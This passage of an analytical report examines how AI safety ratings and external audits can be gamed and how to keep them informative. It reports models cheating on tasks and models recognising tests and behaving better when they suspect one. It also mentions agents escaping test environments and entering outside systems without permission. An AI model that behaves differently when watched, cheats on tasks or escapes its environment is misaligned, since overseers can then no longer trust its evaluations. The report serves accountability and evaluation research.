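The ranking of developers also differs between tests. All three OpenAI models cheated more often than both Anthropic models in AISI's tests, but OpenAI's latest models cheated least in Gray Swan's. OpenAI may have improved its models between July and December, or the ranking may depend on whether the task is hacking or office work. Telling these explanations apart would require running the same test on both generations of models.

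*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) tries to remove the need for a judge by planting a shortcut in each task and using software to detect whether a model takes it. The resulting count is reliable for the planted shortcuts but excludes any that a model invents for itself.

### Public and hidden prompts in AILuminate

A rater can also measure how far developers have prepared for its test. MLCommons, an industry consortium, released a safety benchmark called AILuminate in December 2024. It covers 12 kinds of harm, such as advice on making weapons or encouragement of self-harm, with about 24,000 prompts that might draw harmful answers. Half are practice prompts that developers can use while they improve their models. MLCommons keeps the other half hidden and bases its official grades on it.

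Suppose a model answers 99% of the practice prompts safely but only 93% of the hidden ones. If the two halves are equally difficult, about six points of the practice score come from preparation that doesn't carry over to new prompts. A model that scores 97% on both is safer, even though its practice score is lower. Tuning a model to the practice prompts can still benefit customers if the model learns a general rule, and it raises the score on the hidden half only in that case.

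The split works only while the hidden prompts stay hidden, and each official test sends them to the model. MLCommons' members also include developers whose models it grades, so those companies have a say in the test. Every grade except the highest is relative to reference models, so "Good" means about as safe as comparable models at the time. It doesn't mean the model is safe enough for a particular use.

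### Models that recognise a test

Hidden questions do not help if a model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Models can sometimes recognize a test because the scenario often contains clues, such as an invented company, an oddly convenient temptation or a task with no real consequences. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. This figure is more than a year old and applies to one model. The true rate of recognition was probably higher, because the figure includes only cases in which the model stated its suspicion.

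A model's ability to recognise tests matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic's researchers examined this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by weakening the internal patterns that accompanied its suspicion of being tested. The model then behaved somewhat worse, which suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test. The size of this effect is uncertain because the intervention may also have disturbed other parts of the model.

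A score on such a test measures how a model behaves when it may recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of the runs it recognises as tests and in 10% of the runs it takes for real work. If it recognises 80% of a rater's scenarios as tests, the rater will record a cheating rate of 2.8%, while customers experience 10%. If the developer's next model recognises every scenario but is otherwise the same, the recorded rate will fall by almost two-thirds, to 1%, while the customers' rate will stay at 10%.

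## Which design features keep an AI safety rating informative

Raters can prevent many kinds of undeserved scores, though they cannot yet stop a model from recognising a test. Nine design features could help, and the table grades the evidence for each. "Strong" means a randomised experiment found a large effect. "Moderate" means real data show an effect, or show the problem the feature addresses, but other explanations are possible. "Weak" means the argument rests on a few cases or on theory.

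| Feature | Best evidence | Grade | Main cost | AI raters that have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled pay, assigned assessors and back-checks together | False reports of compliance fell by about 80% in Gujarat | Strong | Needs a body with power over the rated firms | None of the main ones |
| Money from outside the rated firm, or from a pool | S&P's ratings rose once issuers paid | Moderate | Small budgets, donors' interests | AI Safety Index, UK AI Security Institute |
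| Assigned and rotated assessors | Part of the Gujarat reform | Moderate | Lost expertise | None of the main ones |
| Inclusion without consent | MITRE's tests shrank from 30 vendors to 11 | Moderate | Less inside information | AI Safety Index, SaferAI, transparency index |
| Public criteria with hidden, renewed items | Training on Arena data doubled a model's win rate on a related test | Moderate | Outsiders cannot judge the items | AILuminate, Gray Swan |
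| Testing the version customers use | Qihoo 360 and Llama 4 Maverick | Weak | Frequent retesting | Arena, by written confirmation |
| Published component scores and weights | Outsiders could check vendors' claims about MITRE's tests | Weak | Shows firms the cheapest points | SaferAI, transparency index |
| Back-checks with penalties | Reported pollution rose again when pay depended on accuracy | Moderate | A second assessment | None of the main ones |
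| Limits on advertising | Several vendors claimed to have won the same test | Weak | Policing the claims | AI Safety Index in part, through absolute grades |
| Several competing raters | Bond ratings got worse as competition grew | Mixed | Rating shopping | Most, in effect |

### Who pays and who assesses

A rater that earns nothing from the companies it grades loses no income when it gives a low grade. The history of S&P's bond ratings suggests that ratings become more generous, though not always less useful, when the rated firm pays for them.

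Companies can also pay for ratings through a shared fund instead of paying their own assessors directly. If nine developers each contribute $2 million a year and an independent board decides how to spend it, a developer that leaves after a bad grade removes a ninth of the money instead of one assessor's whole fee. All nine could still leave together, so the arrangement is safest when a law or large customers require developers to take part.

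Funders other than the rated companies have interests too. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that wants AI companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He argues that many of the members have people in common and grew with funding from effective altruism, a charitable movement that funds much of the work on AI risk. For example, a board member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used to advise Transluce, another evaluator. Agreement between two evaluators with such ties is less reassuring, though the ties do not show that any result was wrong.

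Public money does not guarantee independence either. Staff at the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

A company that chooses its assessor can pick a lenient one and drop a strict one. Assigning assessors at random removes that choice, and rotating them keeps assessor and company from growing too close. Rotation alone is not enough, since Gujarat's auditors cheated despite a three-year limit.

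Assigning assessors by lot is harder in AI than in pollution control, because few organisations can evaluate the most capable models and each may need months to learn a developer's systems. A lottery among four qualified assessors would still stop a developer from choosing the most lenient one. A non-renewable three-year term would give the assessor time to use what it had learned. The Future of Life Institute picks its own reviewers, so the companies do not choose them, but it does not assign them by lot.

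### Which companies and versions to rate

Rating companies without their consent keeps bad results visible, which a voluntary test like MITRE's cannot guarantee. The main AI scorecards already include companies that do not cooperate.

A rater has less evidence about companies that don't answer its questions. Giving no credit for an unanswered question makes the rating partly a measure of cooperation, but leaving the question out of the score lets a company hide its weakest point. It would help to publish two grades, one based only on public evidence and one that adds what the company disclosed to the rater. If a company scored 1.8 on the first and 2.4 on the second, readers would know that 0.6 points came from answers that a less cooperative competitor might also have been able to give.

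Testing the version customers use prevents vendors from submitting a different one for testing, as Qihoo 360 did with its antivirus software and Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick. Arena relies on the developer's written assurance that the tested and released versions match. A rater could check this by opening ordinary accounts under names the developer doesn't recognise and repeating part of the test. The two cases show that substitution happens, but nobody has measured how much such checks reduce it.

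The check must also be repeated, because developers often change their models. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A grade should therefore carry the model's version and an expiry date, and lapse early if the developer makes an important change.

### What to publish and what to hide

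If a rater publishes its criteria but hides its test items, companies know which qualities matter but can't prepare for particular questions. Testing a model on its developer's servers exposes the items, however, so the rater has to replace some of them each time. If the model scored lower on equally difficult new items, the difference would also show how much the old ones had leaked.

Good test questions are expensive to write. Outsiders also cannot object to unfair questions they have never seen, though a rater can reduce this problem by publishing questions when it retires them.

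Raters should usually publish component scores. A reader who cares about security but not about a company's legal structure can then change the weights, and outsiders can find mistakes. The Future of Life Institute could publish each reviewer's grades without naming the reviewer.

But companies can also use published weights to find the points that are easiest to earn. If rewriting a policy earns as many points as a year of security work, some companies will rewrite the policy. Hiding the weights would make this harder, but it would also let the rater change them unseen, as Gartner's analysts could in 2013. Fixing and publishing the weights before anyone assigns scores prevents such hidden changes. Giving more weight to what companies do than to what they write makes it harder to raise a score through paperwork alone.

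### Back-checks, advertising and competition

Back-checks deter assessors from grading leniently, provided the penalty is large enough. Suppose a lenient grade is worth $100,000 in future work and a second team rechecks 20% of grades. Even if the recheck always detects leniency, the penalty has to exceed $500,000 for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. A warning would not be enough, but losing a licence to audit might be.

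Among AI raters, the transparency index comes closest to this kind of check, because two researchers score each indicator independently. But they belong to the same team, and neither faces a penalty for mistakes. A stricter version would have an outside team rescore a random fifth of a scorecard's indicators from the same evidence, and would publish how often the two teams disagreed. Checks on confidential evidence would be harder to arrange, because the company would have to give a second group of outsiders access to it.

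Limits on advertising address another weakness, that many readers see only what a rated firm sends them. For instance, most online views of Gartner's 2014 network chart were of copies that vendors had bought. A rater could require every advertisement that cites its rating to show the overall grade, the date and the worst component score. Forrester and IDC already control how vendors quote their ratings, but no good evidence shows that such rules leave buyers better informed. A rater that sells the right to quote its ratings also gains a reason to please the firms it rates highly.

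A second rater can expose the first one's mistakes, but it also gives companies another rating to choose from. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studied the growth of Fitch, a third large bond-rating agency. As Fitch gained market share, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became worse at predicting default.

Whether more raters help readers probably depends on who starts the rating. Bond issuers pay the agencies that rate them and can switch to another agency, whereas several groups grade AI companies without asking the companies first. More of these unsolicited scorecards should help readers, as long as the raters don't rely on the same evidence. More auditors competing for a developer's contract could have the opposite effect.

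### Why deep assessment needs permission

Most of these features are easiest to apply from outside a company, but the most important evidence is often internal. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a safety test or reveal whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Outsiders also can't see how a company uses a model before release, when the model may already be able to do harm.

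A company can refuse an assessor access to its files or set conditions on that access. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An assessor that insists on publishing everything may get no access, but accepting every condition may produce a report that readers cannot trust. A scorecard based on public evidence avoids negotiating for access, but it has to accept much of what companies write without verifying it.

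A law could end the bargaining over access by requiring companies to grant it, as bank supervision does. Without such a law, a rater can at least publish the terms it accepted and what the company refused to show. It could also grade every company from the outside and add inside assessments of those that agree, which would give a company less to gain from refusing.

### What the audit proposals recommend

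Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify companies' safety and security claims and to judge their practices against outside standards. Auditors would see model internals, training processes and governance records, and interview staff. A company could protect its most sensitive material by showing it to only a few auditors on its premises.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first describes the best current practice and would be the baseline. The second, a near-term goal for the leading companies, requires auditors to see more confidential information and rely less on what the company says. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. Even at the recommended level, auditors could therefore fail to detect that a company was deliberately misleading them.

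For independence, the paper recommends:

- mandatory disclosure of financial relationships
- standard contract terms, to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor
- waiting periods before people move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction
- urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit

It also proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees accounting firms, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Revocation would supply the penalty that back-checks need. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or might audit it, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits, although several of the rules would restrict those organisations.

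*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower check, in which an outsider reviews whether a company follows its own published safety framework. The paper lists possible reviewers, from accounting firms to specialist evaluators, and describes three versions of the review.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
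|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | An accounting firm and an AI evaluator | An accounting firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | How the company says it governs itself | Internal procedures and staff interviews as well | Operational records and technical systems as well |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company falls short | No delay to its plans | Some delays until it complies in a few key areas | Some delays until it complies in key areas |
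| Timing | When the company decides | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would tell the public almost nothing, because a company could announce that a respected firm had reviewed it whatever the firm had found. Any company that paid for a review could make the same announcement. The review could still help the company's board, but only if the board acted on the findings.

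Even a comprehensive review would measure compliance, not whether the framework is good enough. A company that keeps 15 of its 20 promises complies with 75% of its framework. If it deletes the five it broke, it will comply fully without being any safer. Reviewers could prevent this by also reporting compliance with the previous year's version, which would be useful now that several leading companies have weakened their frameworks.

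Access carries risks for the company. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. Reviewers might see details of security systems or, in the worst case, leak model weights. The paper recommends logging every file a reviewer opens, keeping sensitive documents in a supervised room and vetting reviewers as strictly as staff. It also warns that some costs are the same whatever the size of the review, so a requirement would burden small developers most, much as Gartner's thresholds burden small vendors.

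The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which academics wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, argues that companies' internal and contracted teams cannot match the numbers, expertise and independence of outside researchers. Developers' terms of service can deter these researchers, because anyone who tries to make a model misbehave may lose their account or be sued. The report therefore recommends a safe harbour, a legal protection for good-faith research similar to the protections for people who look for security flaws.

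Brundage and colleagues also support safe harbours, but only for people who follow established good practice. That condition is sensible for auditors with access to model weights, but it could be a barrier for people testing a public chatbot if only accredited organisations can meet it. A safe harbour would have helped NSS Labs when CrowdStrike sued it, though it cannot make a company hand over internal documents.

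### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "employee-like access" for evaluators working inside the company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority held by METR, which Amodei named as an example. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. The promise has some force because openly revoking access would embarrass Anthropic, but the company could narrow access gradually and attract less attention.

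Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise days later. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

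OpenAI's outside assessors work under different terms. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), and they are looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. METR sets its own priorities in examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce).

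Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the conditions on what Apollo may publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

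The right to report a refusal is valuable. If Apollo wrote that OpenAI had declined to confirm 12 of 15 statements, readers would learn something even without seeing the statements, but they couldn't tell whether OpenAI was hiding bad news or protecting trade secrets. An outside arbitrator with access to the unredacted report could judge which it was, although OpenAI would have to trust the arbitrator with its secrets too.

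Goodfire's role is closer to consulting, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz says that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it deserves less weight than an independent assessment.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly allow this, since early publication can help attackers. A fixed limit, such as 90 days, would keep a reasonable delay from becoming indefinite.

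### The auditors that six companies agreed to hire

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to bring in external auditors by December 31, 2026. They made the underlying commitment in a White House accord on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that hears from all of them.

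The companies agreed on the dates at a December 3 meeting with the administration's AI task force. Each is to form its internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and will aim to hold the board committee's first meeting.

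The word "hire" suggests that each company will choose and pay its own auditor, and the announced commitments include no common fund, lottery or rotation. Gujarat had essentially the same arrangement before its reform, but with a regulator behind it. The accord is voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

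Having the auditor report to an independent board committee is a safeguard, because directors who are not managers have less reason to bury a bad report. This safeguard would be stronger if the committee also selected and dismissed the auditor. If each company writes its own internal standards under the accord, a company could set modest ones and still get a clean report from an auditor that only checks whether it meets them.

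Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors and sees a "giant loophole" in the deal. Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so it could gain from stricter requirements, but her question is fair. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling the accord, and Mowshowitz considers that plausible. But if an assessment of one training run counts, two companies could both say they have an external auditor even if one received far less scrutiny than the other.

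The companies could fix much of this without waiting for a law. They could publish each auditor's fee, scope and contract terms, bar auditors from selling them other services, and let auditors announce publicly if they resign or are dismissed. Allowing these announcements would make it harder for a company to replace a strict auditor quietly.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Inside access is of little use if employees are afraid to talk to the people who have it. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation found that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

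The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He also wrote that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

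OpenAI has not described the alleged violations in detail, so outsiders cannot judge which account is right. An employer can have good reason to punish a leak even to an approved evaluator, because approval to discuss one incident may not cover everything else. But whichever account is right, employees who don't know which conversations are safe may answer only the narrowest questions. Homewood and colleagues identify this risk of self-censorship in compliance reviews generally.

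OpenAI's rule on confirming what employees tell Apollo protects confidential information better than it protects candour. A company could protect both by giving staff a written list of topics they may discuss with an assessor and promising not to punish honest answers on those topics. The assessor could also speak to randomly chosen employees without managers present.

### Can nine companies validate a rating?

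A safety rating should eventually predict something, such as which companies have fewer serious incidents. A rater could rank the nine companies in the AI Safety Index by grade, wait a year, rank them again by number of incidents and compare the two orders. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies, d is the difference between a company's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Rank 1 goes to the best grade and to the fewest incidents, so a perfect rating would give a correlation of 1. With nine companies, the formula becomes:

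ρ = 1 − Σd² / 120

A correlation passes the usual 5% test if unrelated rankings would produce one at least as far from zero less than 5% of the time. For nine companies without ties, it must be at least about 0.7, so the squared differences in rank can add up to no more than 36. A rating that put eight companies in the right order but placed the worst one first would get only 0.4, because that company would be off by eight places and each of the others by one, making the sum of the squares 72.

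A useful rating could therefore easily fail this test. If the true correlation were 0.5, a rating of nine companies would pass only about one time in four. To pass four times in five, it would need to cover about 30 companies, far more than build the most capable models. Repeating the comparison every year helps less than it seems to, because the companies and many of their policies stay the same.

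A pass would not settle much either, because a single correlation cannot show which of the 37 indicators predicted the incidents, or whether large companies simply had both higher grades and better safety teams.

### Checking indicators one at a time

A rater would learn more by matching separate indicators with specific, dated outcomes.

| Indicator on the day of the rating | Outcome to check later |
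|---|---|
| The company promises a model card with every release | Whether the card appeared by the release date |
| It promises outside testing before release | Whether the testers finished before the release |
| It pays outsiders who report flaws | How many days it took to fix each reported flaw |
| It promises to tell people affected by an incident | How many days passed before it told them |

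Each company can supply several outcomes a year. Suppose nine companies release six models each. Five promised model cards and published them on time for 27 of their 30 releases (90%). The other four made no promise and published them on time for 12 of their 24 (50%). If the releases were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 40 percentage points well under 1% of the time.

The 54 releases are not fully independent, because a company that publishes one card on time will probably publish the next on time too. If the correlation between two releases from the same company is 0.3, the 54 releases contain about as much information as 22 independent ones (54 / (1 + 5 × 0.3)). The gap would then barely be significant at the 5% level. If each company always behaved the same way, the rater would effectively have only nine cases.

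Even then, the result would be easier to use than a correlation for the whole grade. If companies that promise outside testing complete it no more often than companies that don't, the rater knows which indicator to drop or rewrite. A company can also dispute a specific date more easily than a general finding that its grade was wrong.

The rater should publish a short list of indicators, and the checks it plans to run on them, before the outcomes are known. Otherwise, it could test many indicators and advertise only those that pass. If it tested 37 useless indicators at the 5% level, about two would pass by luck on average.

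These checks have one large gap, because a record of ordinary outcomes cannot prove that a company would handle a rare disaster well. The closest available evidence comes from near misses, such as an agent escaping from a test environment. For the AI Safety Index's Existential Safety domain, readers will have to rely mostly on the reviewers' arguments.

### How incident reports could mislead

Companies themselves report many of the incidents a rater would count. Suppose Company A has 10 serious incidents in a year and reports nine, while Company B has 20 and reports five. A count of public reports would make A look almost twice as bad as B, although B has twice as many incidents.

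The bias could even make a good rating look wrong. The AI Safety Index gives credit for reporting incidents, so a company with a high grade may have more incidents on the public record because it discloses them. Anthropic, which has the highest grade, had reported four cases of its models entering outside systems without permission by the time of the September accord. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. A company that has reported no incidents may have safer models, monitor them less closely or be less willing to disclose what it finds.

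A rater should also compare incidents per user or per task where it can, because a model with a billion users has more chances to cause harm than one with a million. For AI agents, incidents per task is probably the better measure, but companies seldom publish the number of tasks.

Pressure to report incidents could reduce the bias if it reaches every company equally. The federal task force told AI companies in October to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The California Report had recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users, which would provide a second source. But a rise in reports after a new rule would not by itself mean that the models had become more dangerous.

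A rater can use the second source to estimate how many incidents companies leave out. Suppose users, customers and other victims identify 20 incidents at each of two companies. Company A had reported 18 of its 20, and Company B had reported five. A probably reports about 90% of its incidents and B about 25%. If A reported 45 incidents in all and B reported 20, the rater could estimate the true totals at 50 and 80. These estimates would be too low if both sources missed the same kind of incident. Both are most likely to miss incidents that happen inside a company before a model's release.
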